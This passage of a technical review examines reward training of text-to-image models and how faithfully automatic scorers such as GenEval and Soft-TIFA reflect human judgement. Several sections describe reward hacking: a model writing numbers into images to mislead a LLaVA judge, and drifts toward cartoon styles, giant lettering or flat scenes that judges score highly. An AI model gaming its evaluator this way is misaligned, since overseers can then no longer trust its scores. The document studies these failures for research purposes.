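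A more direct approach puts the prompt into a question. VQAScore, as Kamath and colleagues set it out, is the probability that the model's answer is "Yes":

$$\text{score} = P\big(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image},\ \text{"Does this image show \{prompt\}? Answer in one word, Yes or No."}\big).$$

The fine-tuned outcome reward model (ORM) in Hong and colleagues' experiments belongs to the same family. Its developers trained a vision-language model to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the reward again comes from the probability of an answer word. A confident model gives values so close to 0 or 1 that many images get the same score, even though a probability can in principle separate any two images.

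A single question about a long prompt also doesn't show which part went wrong. *TIFA* (2023) uses several questions per prompt. A language model writes the questions with expected answers, a vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. The released benchmark has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions, or roughly six per prompt. Kamath and colleagues note that the questions may not cover the whole of a complicated prompt. If no question covers an element, getting it wrong doesn't lower the score.

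Their own method, Soft-TIFA, avoids this by generating the questions from the same templates as the prompts. Each GenEval 2 prompt consists of three to ten atoms (objects, attributes, counts or relations), and each atom gets one question. The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, and the score uses the probability it assigns to each correct answer instead of a yes or no. In Kamath and colleagues' example, FLUX.1-dev generated an image for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" with both counts wrong. The judge assigns a probability of 0.99 to five of the seven correct answers, including the colour of the bicycles, but 0.00000008 to "four" and 0.00000005 to "three".

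The arithmetic mean of the seven numbers is 0.71, close to the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean, the seventh root of their product, is about 0.01 because one tiny factor makes the whole product tiny. The geometric mean is a proxy for a stricter test, whether the entire prompt came out right.

The geometric mean penalizes a wrong answer heavily only when the judge is confident that it is wrong, though. Suppose an image gets one of a prompt's eight atoms wrong, and the judge gives the correct answers for the other seven a probability of 1. If the judge gives the correct eighth answer a probability of 0.00000008, the score is 0.13. If it gives 0.01, the score is 0.56, even though the image is just as wrong. A model trained on this score could gain a lot by producing images that make the judge slightly less certain of such errors. Soft scores may also partly explain why the geometric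 mean is higher than human judgement. Annotators found that 14.3% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images got the whole prompt right, while the geometric mean was 22.8. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the figures were 31.0% and 44.6.

GenEval 2 still has clear advantages over GenEval for evaluation. It has 800 prompts, with 100 at each level from three to ten atoms, and half of its 40 objects come from outside COCO. Counts go up to seven, and prompts can describe one animal chasing another. In the human study, the best generator got every atom right on only 35.8% of prompts, even when a language model had rewritten them in more detail. A reward-trained model therefore has plenty of room to improve and is less likely to have already trained on similar prompts.

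### How well the scores match human judgement

When GenEval came out, its judgments matched people's reasonably well. Ghosh and colleagues collected five annotations for each of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On position prompts, GenEval agreed with the annotators slightly more often (82%) than they agreed with each other (80%). CLIPScore, an older measure that compares numerical encodings of the image and the prompt, reached 80% overall but did far worse on counting.

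The detector can merge overlapping objects of the same kind into one box, and holes in an object can cause errors in the colour check. The detector can also fail on clip art and other simple drawings, which are unlike the photographs it was trained on.

Image generators have changed a great deal since then, but the detector has not. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 new annotations on images from eight generators, with three people judging each image. The table gives the share of images that passed when the prompts were not rewritten.

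| Generator | GenEval checker | Human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

They call this benchmark drift. On the newest model, the checker's score is 17.7 points too low, while papers in this field often report gains of only two or three points. One cause seems to be that newer models draw things in settings that COCO rarely shows. When the generator Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush floating above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes usually appear in bathrooms or in someone's hand, and things in the sky are often birds.

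Category names can also make images fail. For "a purple bear", Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws a purple toy, which the detector labels "teddy bear", a separate COCO category. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models* re-scored those images against the teddy bear category, and all of them passed.

During training, a model can exploit these errors by learning to draw in a style the detector recognises, which raises its score without making it follow prompts any better. People scored FLUX.1-dev about ten points higher than the checker did, so in every hundred images the checker must have rejected at least about ten that people accepted. The true number could be larger, because errors in the opposite direction would narrow the gap. Training on the checker's verdicts also favours those opposite errors, where the detector accepts an image that a person would reject. The study can't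 show how common they become, because it tested generators only as their developers released them.

Replacing the detector with a vision-language model improves agreement but doesn't solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues measured agreement on GenEval 2 by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. When they tested three generations of Qwen models as judges with VQAScore, each did well on generators older than itself and worse on newer ones. Soft-TIFA declined less, possibly because short questions about single elements are easier to answer about unfamiliar kinds of images, but Kamath and colleagues don't rule out the same drift over a longer period.

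Soft-TIFA is still unreliable on verbs. For relations such as "chasing", it gave FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image an average score of 31.4, while human annotators gave the same four generators 65.0. A reward based on Soft-TIFA would give low scores to many good pictures of one animal chasing another.

Earlier evidence was less favourable to question-based scores. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) found that several, including TIFA, did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, especially on a hard set of mistakes that image models naturally make. The judge models have improved since then. On the same GenEval 2 images, VQAScore's agreement with people rose from 87.0% with Qwen2-VL to 92.4% with Qwen3-VL, released about a year later.

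One precaution is to score the same images with a second, unrelated judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 results from both the official Qwen judge and InternVL3.5-38B. If a model has merely learned to get high scores from Qwen, its InternVL score should lag behind. A second judge can't catch faults that the questions don't cover, because both judges answer the same questions.

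### Clean and deformed pictures of the same thing

None of these questions checks whether a giraffe has the right number of legs. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledged that their detector can count the people in a picture but not the fingers on their hands. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one that people had labelled clean and one they had labelled defective. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the clean image and how often it preferred the defective one, which shows how much these checks miss.

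| Scorer | What it rates | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Prompt alignment (detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned ORM | Prompt alignment (vision-language model) | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | Alignment and quality | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 |

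Grounding DINO, a different detector from GenEval's, searches for whatever object names the user supplies. Its score rarely reflects defects, but it doesn't favour them. When it scored the two images in a pair differently, the clean one scored higher 78% of the time. The ORM behaves similarly, favouring the clean image in 74% of such cases.

Individual pairs of clean and defective images show how little the scores reflect visual quality. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", the detector gave both images 1.0 and the ORM gave both 0.0. The two scorers gave opposite results on whether the images matched the prompt, and neither separated the clean image from the deformed one. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the detector gave both images 0.9, while the ORM gave the clean image 0.60 and the defective one 1.0.

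DeQA's failure is more surprising because it is meant to rate image quality. It never gave both images in a pair the same score, but it preferred the clean image in only 104 of 202 pairs, about what chance would give. This affects how to read the Flow-GRPO results, because Liu and colleagues used DeQA to check image quality. A large drop in DeQA, like the one they saw without the KL penalty, is still good evidence of a problem with the images, but a steady score is much weaker evidence that the objects are well formed.

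Hong and colleagues picked the test pairs because one image in each had visible defects, so ties may be more or less common in an ordinary training batch. The table doesn't include GenEval's own checker, but that checker would probably tie at least as often as Grounding DINO did, since its graded reward can take only a few values on most prompts.

### Why a tie is enough

Training can reinforce a deformed image even when the reward only ties it with a clean one. Suppose a group for "four giraffes" contains four images. One is clean and shows four giraffes. Another shows four, but two of them share a leg. The other two are clean but show three giraffes each. The scores are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update reinforces the image with the shared leg as strongly as the clean image of four giraffes, and it pushes the model away from the two clean images of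 three.

Over many groups, this cancels out only if deformities are equally common in high-scoring and low-scoring images. That may well be false for counting, because squeezing one more giraffe into the frame is an easy way to reach the right number but can also easily leave two giraffes sharing a leg. Deformities can also be a side effect of another change that raises the score. The reward doesn't discourage them until the damage is bad enough to make the detector miss an object or to change a VQA answer.

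Better judges of prompt alignment won't fix this, because under the usual definition of alignment, a malformed image and a well-formed one should score the same if both match the prompt. Kamath and colleagues asked annotators separately whether an image matches the prompt and whether its objects are well formed. Their instructions include a picture for "two dogs" in which one dog has two faces, and the correct answers are yes to the first question and no to the second. The first answer becomes no only when the objects are too malformed to identify, as in another example with a baseball bat and a bear. A perfect alignment reward would therefore give the picture with the two-faced dog the highest score.

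*DynEval* classifies GenEval, TIFA, VQAScore and GenEval 2 as not assessing image quality. Its own evaluator generates separate questions about realism and the structure of each object. Hong and colleagues similarly built an extra reward that penalises defects.

These checks also miss content the prompt didn't request, because their questions come from the prompt. If a model adds the same orange sunset to every picture, the answers to questions about four giraffes don't change. To detect such patterns, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* has a vision-language model answer four extra yes/no questions about visual style, regardless of the prompt.

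These scorers cannot measure variety between images because they grade one image at a time. If all 24 images in a group show the same four giraffes in the same pose, each gets full marks. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward does nothing to restore variety.

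## How far do the scores rise, and how much of the rise is real skill?

Reward training greatly raises prompt-alignment scores. On GenEval, most of the rise seems to be real skill. But almost all the evidence for that comes from automatic judges, and the most detailed study relies on the same detector that supplied the reward.

### The headline gains

Researchers were training image models on an object detector's output before Flow-GRPO. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on more than a million prompts that paired two objects, such as "an apple next to an avocado". The reward was the average confidence with which the detector, UniDet, found the two objects. On test prompts, this average rose from 0.094 to 0.221 for objects that appeared in training and from 0.102 to 0.231 for objects that did not.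 The reward did not depend on where the objects were, so the experiment could show only that the model had become more likely to draw both.

GenEval also grades counts, colours and positions. Liu and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's overall score from 0.63 to 0.95, with counting rising from 0.50 to 0.95 and position from 0.24 to 0.99. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.84 overall. They made the training prompts from GenEval's own templates and gave the weakest skills the largest share. Of every 17 prompts, seven were for position, five for counting and none for single objects. They removed every prompt that matched a test prompt, even if it named the objects in a different order, so the model couldn't memorise the test. However, the test still used the same templates, 80 objects and detector as training.

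Some later gains look larger because they start lower. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took the same model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from 0.24 to 0.98 in under 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. But *DiffusionNFT* trained and tested the model without guidance, which normally strengthens the prompt's influence on the image, and the model is much worse without it. *GuidanceNFT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.283 without guidance and 0.636 with it, so about half of the rise from 0.24 to 0.98 only makes up for the missing guidance. That half can be achieved without a detector reward. In the *GuidanceNFT* experiments, DiffusionNFT training on a combination of learned rewards took the unguided model to 0.671.

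The difference between GenEval scores of 0.95 and 0.98 probably means little. *EPIC* describes GenEval as substantially saturated and treats it as secondary evidence, relying mainly on GenEval 2.

GenEval 2 leaves more room for scores to rise. *Flow-DPPO* includes results for plain Flow-GRPO trained on 20,000 prompts made from the GenEval 2 templates and tested on the official 800. The scores below use the geometric version of Soft-TIFA, the VQA score that drops sharply when any one element of the prompt is wrong. The last column shows results from training with three additional rewards for general appeal and similarity to the prompt.

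| Generator | Before training | GenEval 2 reward only | GenEval 2 and three other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 12.4 | 56.6 | 39.9 |
| FLUX.2-klein (9B) | 25.4 | 84.5 | 46.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 23.3 | 87.8 | – |

These numbers are hard to take at face value. After training, FLUX.1-dev scores nearly twice as high as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and human annotators rated even Gemini well below its score. FLUX.1-dev was trained on the same templates, and its reward was the same score used to evaluate it. Stable Diffusion's starting score of 12.4 was probably measured without guidance too, because the preference scores listed beside it are close to the unguided ones in *GuidanceNFT* and well below the guided ones.

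Some independent evidence suggests that prompt alignment improved. The runs trained only on GenEval 2 did not use the CLIP score as a reward, yet it rose on the same 800 prompts from 0.250 to 0.297 for Stable Diffusion and from 0.297 to 0.331 for FLUX.1-dev. But CLIP is poor at counting, so this can't confirm a rise of 44 or 64 points on prompts full of counts.

### Does the skill carry over?

A model that had only learned quirks of GenEval's checker should gain little on other tests. Liu and colleagues ran their GenEval-trained model on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relationships.

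| T2I-CompBench++ category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2D-spatial | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| 3D-spatial | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Numeracy | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The largest gain is in 2D-spatial relations, which are similar to those in GenEval's position prompts. The texture score, which the training reward did not measure, fell slightly. T2I-CompBench++ grades spatial relations with UniDet rather than GenEval's detector, so the spatial gain is unlikely to come from the quirks of one detector.

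Liu and colleagues also trained a model on 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes and tested it on the other 20. The table shows this run next to the main one.

| GenEval skill | Before, main run | After, main run | Before, unseen classes | After, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
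| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Colours on two objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The overall gain on unseen classes is about four fifths of the gain in the main run. The gains in position and counting shrink the most, which suggests that the model learned these skills partly in a general way and partly for particular objects. Counting also carried over to larger numbers, but less well. The model trained on two to four objects still got the count wrong about half the time when prompted for five or six.

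Whether a gain on one score carries over to others depends on how much of the prompt the reward covers. In the *GuidanceNFT* experiments, training a guided model on the GenEval reward also raised its score for writing requested text in the image, from 0.532 to 0.674. DiffusionNFT without guidance, trained on text alone, reached 0.971 on text, but its GenEval score fell from 0.283 to 0.035, so such a model can write the requested words and leave out the rest of the scene.

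### A stricter rule makes the gain larger

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models* (Cheng Zhang and Jiesong Liu, November 2026) breaks down the Flow-GRPO gain by skill. It grades mainly by the strict rule, which fails an image that contains more objects than the prompt specifies. When both rules are applied to the same images, training raises the score from 0.64 to 0.94 under the official rule and from 0.51 to 0.91 under the strict rule.

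The gain grows from 0.30 to 0.40 under the stricter test because extra objects spoil 13% of the reference model's images but under 3% of the trained model's. On prompts for two objects, the reference model scores 0.78 on the official test and 0.50 on the stricter one. The Flow-GRPO reward penalises extra objects on every prompt, so training reduced a fault that the official score mostly does not count against a model.

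### One image against many tries

A higher score can hide two different changes. Some seeds already lead the reference model to a correct image, and training may just make more seeds do so. Training may also make the model produce correct images that it almost never drew from any seed. Zhang and Liu told these changes apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ images made for a prompt is correct. If $m$ of the $n$ images generated for a prompt are correct, an unbiased estimate is

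$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ images picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If 8 of 32 images are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 0.70.

They ran the reference model and the released Flow-GRPO model on GenEval's 553 prompts, none of which appeared in training, with the same 32 seeds for both. The sampler added no noise, so only the seed varied. The last column below shows how many images the reference model needs for its pass@k to reach the Flow-GRPO model's pass@1.

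| Skill | Reference pass@1 | Reference pass@32 | Trained pass@1 | Trained pass@32 | Reference images that match one trained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | More than 128 |
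| Colours on two objects | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 31 |

The average of 31 images for the whole benchmark does not match any single skill. Five skills need 4 to 10 images, while 128 are not enough for position.

### Sharpening

Zhang and Liu call a skill sharpened if the reference model can match the trained model's single-image success rate with 32 or fewer tries, and training raises pass@32 (the chance that at least one of 32 images is correct) by no more than 0.02. Single objects, two objects, counting and colours all meet this test. In counting, the reference model gets the number right in 55% of its images, but with 32 tries it succeeds at least once on nearly every prompt. Training raises the single-image success rate to 94%, about what the reference model achieves with eight tries.

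Someone with enough computing power could get much of this gain without training, by generating several images and keeping the one the detector scores highest. Zhang and Liu estimate that choosing among eight images would recover 90% of the gain on the five skills other than position, but only 41% on position. Generating eight images takes eight times as long, so a user still benefits from a model that gets the image right the first time.

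The test can't show much else on these four skills, because the reference model already solves 347 of their 353 prompts within 32 tries, leaving training almost no new ones to solve. Three of the other six prompts went from no successes to at least 20 in 32, including "a carrot and a couch", which reached 31. The remaining three are colour prompts that stayed at zero, including the purple bear, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear.

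### Unlocking

On position, by contrast, the reference model failed all 32 tries on 31 of the 100 prompts, and the trained model solves those 31 at a mean rate of 93%. Many are ordinary requests, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". Zhang and Liu use "unlocking" for cases like this, where even 32 images from the reference model do not match one from the trained model.

They then generated 128 images per position prompt with the reference model. Its pass@128 was 0.89, still below the 0.94 that the trained model reaches with a single image. The trained model solves the eleven prompts that the reference model never solved 92% of the time. Zero successes in 128 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, so training may have made very rare successes common on these prompts.

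The reference model's errors are mostly in the layout. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually draws a dog wearing a tie. The detector finds both objects in 30 of 32 images, but the dog is not on the right in any of them. Across the 31 unsolved prompts, the reference model draws both objects in 28% of its 128 images and arranges them correctly in 5% of those. When the trained model draws both, it arranges them correctly 98% of the time.

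A position prompt's success rate after training hardly depends on its rate before, which is the strongest evidence that the gain on position prompts differs from sharpening. Position prompts that the reference model never solved end at 0.93, and those it solved 9 to 16 times in 32 end at 0.95. On the other five skills, the same two groups end at 0.31 and 0.93. If training only made existing successes more common, position prompts with no successes should have stayed behind as well.

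Prompts for two coloured objects fall in between, though the official rule counts this skill as sharpened. As in sharpening, one image from the trained model is as likely to pass as the best of eight from the reference model, but pass@32 also rises from 0.90 to 0.98. Nine of the ten previously unsolved prompts gain at least one success, but the average success rate across the ten is only 24%. The tenth, "a black kite and a green bear", stays at zero because the model draws the kite as a bird of prey.

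Zhang and Liu found a similar mixture in a model that Liu and colleagues had trained to write text in images. It writes the requested string correctly in 64% of images, up from 19%, and one of its images is about as likely to be correct as at least one of 12 from the reference model. It also gets right 37 of the 42 strings that the reference model never got right in 32 tries. Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 images is correct, rose by 0.11 for strings of up to 13 characters and by 0.26 for those of 17 or more.

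The share of the GenEval gain that comes from unlocking depends on how it is counted. Prompts that the reference model never solved in 32 tries account for 15% of the gain. This is a minimum, because a position prompt counts as already solved if a single seed succeeded by luck. Position prompts as a whole account for 35%, and choosing the best of 32 reference images would leave 15% of the gain unrecovered. By any of these counts, most of the rise from 0.51 to 0.91 comes from images that the reference model could already draw with a few more tries.

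### Why one training run does both

Zhang and Liu begin their explanation with a single prompt. Because the network treats similar noise similarly, reinforcing a group's best images also makes nearby seeds produce images like them. In the extreme case, every seed produces one of the group's best images, so the weights reproduce the effect of best-of-24 selection. A group with no correctly arranged image provides no training signal for arrangement, so if the model could learn each prompt only from that prompt's own images, the 31 unsolved prompts would have stayed unsolved.

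But all prompts share the same weights. Suppose an update for prompt $c$ changes the weights in the direction that raises its expected reward, $\nabla_\theta J(c)$. To a first approximation, the log-likelihood of a denoising path $\tau'$ for some other prompt changes by

$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau')^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta J(c),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, successes on one prompt make correct images more likely on the other, even if that other prompt has never had a success. This should happen when many prompts fail for a common reason, such as a habit of laying out objects with little regard for "left of". Some of them also have to succeed, and together they have to make up enough of the training data for the common direction to stand out.

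Position prompts meet these conditions. The reference model arranges the objects correctly in 39% of the images in which it draws both, so it has successes to learn from, and position prompts make up 41% of the training samples. The purple bear prompt doesn't meet them. The model fails on it because it associates the word "bear" with toys, and learning to put cups to the left of umbrellas doesn't change that association.

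An experiment by Zhang and Liu also fits this account. Flow-GRPO trains only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, so they could vary the strength of the training's effect by scaling the adapter. At half strength, pass@1 on position was 0.59 and pass@16 was already 0.96, compared with 0.16 and 0.60 with no adapter. The whole improvement therefore lies along one line in weight space, as it would if a common direction were responsible. However, pass@16 would rise ahead of pass@1 whatever raised the success rate, so its early rise is weak evidence about the cause.

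Zhang and Liu didn't measure whether the gradients line up. Of all the skills, position also has the most room to improve and the largest share of the training data. Counting has 29% of the samples and shows no unlocking, but it had almost no room to improve. The released models aren't enough to separate these possible causes.

### Which comes first in training

To see the order in which changes happen during training, Zhang and Liu trained adapters on a single GPU, with groups of 8 images instead of 24. They used 60 of the 80 object classes for training and kept 20 for testing. After training on all skills with 14,000 images, pass@1 had risen from 0.51 to 0.56 on official prompts that were not in the training set, and from 0.46 to 0.53 on prompts about the held-out objects. Nearly all of this gain was on prompts the reference model could already solve. On every skill, one try with the trained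 model succeeded about as often as at least one of two tries with the reference model.

A longer run used only position prompts for training. The last two columns show the success rate on prompts that the reference model never solved in 32 tries.

| Images generated in training | Pass@1, both objects in training | Pass@1, both objects held out | Unsolved prompts, both in training | Unsolved prompts, both held out |
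|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

For the first 26,000 images, scores rise equally for practised and unpractised objects, and scores on the unsolved prompts barely change. The model begins to solve those prompts later, mainly when they involve objects it has practised arranging. An early rise in reward is therefore weak evidence that a model is gaining a new ability.

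Training on the exact test prompts didn't seem to help. Of the 59 test prompts whose objects both appeared in training, 50 were also training prompts and 9 were not. After 78,000 images, both sets had a pass@1 of 0.53. Each training prompt came up only about once, so the model had little chance to improve on any one of them.

The gap between the two groups may narrow with more training. These runs were very short, since 95,000 images is only about 82 rounds of the size Flow-GRPO recommends, and Zhang and Liu say they don't know why progress stalled after 78,000. In Liu and colleagues' test on 20 unseen classes, the position score still rose from 0.26 to 0.84. That is well below the 0.99 in their main run, but far higher than expected if the model had to learn every object separately.

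### Could the rise be exploitation?

The gains on position are the strongest evidence that the model has become better at following prompts, and has not only learned to draw what the detector recognises. When both objects are present, the share arranged correctly rises from 39% to 98%. A detector that can find a dog and a tie is unlikely to mix up which side each is on, so it's hard to see how a quirk of the detector could produce that rise. The gain on T2I-CompBench++ also suggests that the improvement is real.

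The other half of the position gain is easier to doubt. The share of images in which the detector finds both objects exactly once rises from 40% to 96%. Some of this rise must be real skill, because the reference model often leaves an object out or hides it behind the other. But the trained model also tends to draw the two objects apart on a plain background, which makes them easier to detect. Part of the rise may therefore come from prompts where a person would have accepted the image drawn before training but the detector did not.

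Errors of this kind probably inflate the headline gain. On GenEval images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a bigger version of the same generator, people passed about seven points more than the checker did. If the checker underscored the Medium model by the same amount before training, people would have scored it at about 0.70 instead of 0.63. If people agreed with the checker's score of 0.95 after training, the true gain would be about 25 points instead of 32. That would still be a large improvement, but nobody has measured how people would score the trained model.

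The pass@k results have a subtler weakness, because Zhang and Liu's study judges images with the same detector that supplies the reward. Suppose the reference model never draws a prompt correctly, but the detector wrongly accepts 3% of its images. Over 32 independent tries, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 62%, so the prompt would usually count as one the model can already solve. Training would then make the wrongly accepted images more common, and the results would look just like sharpening. Choosing the best of eight images with the same detector would reproduce the gain, because the detector would accept the same incorrect images.

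This matters less for unlocking on position, where wrong acceptances seem less likely, and more for colours, where the checker agrees less well with people. The detector also misses much of what can go wrong. The Flow-GRPO model trained without a KL penalty scores 0.92 under the strict rule, about the same as the regular model's 0.91, although its images are visibly worse. Zhang and Liu had no human evaluation and studied only one generator and one training method. A direct test of the sharpening result would be to have people grade the 32 images per prompt from both models without knowing which model made each image.

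## What goes wrong in the images, and how is it noticed?

A model's images can score high on prompt alignment and still be damaged in several ways. Some damage is obvious at a glance, such as a number written across the image in place of the right number of animals. Other damage, such as a loss of variety, shows only when someone compares many images from the same prompt. Researchers found most of these failures by eye, then looked for automatic scores that would detect them during training.

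### Writing the answer into the picture

Black and colleagues used DDPO to train an image model on prompts of the form "n animals", with the reward coming from LLaVA. The trained model wrote the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA's answer was six, matching the lettering.

Researchers call this a typographic attack, in which words in an image override what the image shows. The trick presumably arose by accident. Image generators often produce stray lettering, and if one image happened to contain something like a "six" that LLaVA repeated in its description, that image would have outscored the others and training would have made the steps that produced it more likely. The poor spelling fits this account, since the lettering only had to be recognisable to LLaVA to earn the reward.

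GenEval's detector is immune to this trick because it outputs only boxes and categories and does not read words in the image. VQA rewards use models like LLaVA and remain vulnerable in principle, though a stronger model may be harder to mislead.

### Drifting towards what the judge reads easily

Other runs produced images that did match the prompt, but in a style nobody had requested. DDPO's main alignment experiment used 45 common animals and three activities, in prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". As the images matched the prompts better, nearly all of them also became cartoon-like or artistic. Black and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that pretraining images of animals doing household chores are more often cartoons than photographs, so a model that gets better at drawing such scenes may shift towards cartoons. The second is that LLaVA, which is used to compute the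 reward, may more easily recognise the content of a simple cartoon.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, later ran DDPO on the same kind of prompt with CLIPScore instead of LLaVA as the reward. Every DDPO image they show for these prompts is a cartoon, so a bias in LLaVA can't be the whole explanation. They favour a version of the pretraining hypothesis, in which cartoons score higher because such prompts usually appear with cartoons in the training data. But CLIP was also trained on captioned web images and may have the same bias as LLaVA.

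Results from their variant of the training suggest how the cartoon style gets in. The variant compares only images that branch off from the same half-finished picture. Those images already share a style, so style can't determine which ones score higher, and the trained model mostly kept Stable Diffusion's original look. In ordinary DDPO, the images for a prompt differ in style from the start, so if cartoons score slightly higher for any reason, the update reinforces them.

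Flow models drift similarly when the reward comes from a program that reads text in images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, trained FLUX.1-dev to write requested words. The program had trouble with slanted letters and gave 0.50 out of 1 to an image whose slanted text a person would read as correct. The model trained with Flow-GRPO learned to write large, upright letters and scored 1.0. In one image, a map became a giant banner with none of the map's elements left. *GRPO-Guard* describes the same problem in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the lettering filled more of the picture as training went on.

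### Scenes reduced to their subjects

Images from models trained on GenEval tend to lose their backgrounds. In Wang and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run on FLUX.1-dev, image detail had almost disappeared by the time the GenEval score reached 0.85, and at 0.89 the images were close to flat drawings. Some of these images received the maximum score, as did far more detailed ones.

The damage appears from the start of the denoising process. At each step, a flow model's predicted velocity implies an estimate of the finished image. *GRPO-Guard* compares these estimates from the reference model with those from the same model after training without a KL penalty. In the noisiest steps, the trained model's estimates contain little besides the main subjects, such as a dog and a table without surroundings. In the last steps, the reference model refines fine detail, but the trained model leaves noise and artefacts.

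Hong and colleagues tried to find out which reward causes which fault. They trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: Grounding DINO (an object detector), the fine-tuned ORM (a vision-language model), HPS (a predictor of human preference), and a mix of HPS and Grounding DINO. Janus-Pro is autoregressive, so it builds an image piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the earlier ones, and has no denoising steps. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about which faults these rewards fail to penalise, but not about how diffusion training goes wrong.

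| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Its own | Human preference, aesthetic appeal, image quality (DeQA) |
| Fine-tuned ORM | Its own | Human preference, aesthetic appeal, image quality (DeQA) |
| HPS | Its own, aesthetic appeal | Object correctness, match to the prompt |

The mixed reward gave steadier and more moderate gains. Three broader scores (PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward) showed no consistent upward trend under any of the rewards. VQAScore also measures alignment, so the gains on the detector and ORM rewards did not reliably carry over even to another score of the same kind. In the HPS run, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

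As one would expect from the rewards, training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated colours. Training on Grounding DINO or the ORM produced simple scenes built around the objects named in the prompt, much like the flat drawings from FLUX.1-dev.

It is less clear that the pictures became less realistic overall. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade images made from the prompts in WISE, a separate benchmark that requires some world knowledge. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, mooncakes. The table shows GPT-4o's realism grades for the two sizes of Janus-Pro.

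| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Realism, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 |
| Fine-tuned ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 |

On the small model, every reward raised GPT-4o's realism grade, including the two that lowered DeQA. On the larger model, Grounding DINO and HPS lowered the grade. The small model started from a low level, so almost any training that made objects more recognisable might have looked like progress.

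### Deformed and merged objects

Models trained on each of Hong and colleagues' four rewards produced images with malformed objects and bodies, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Mixing HPS with Grounding DINO did not remove these distortions, which makes sense if neither reward penalises them.

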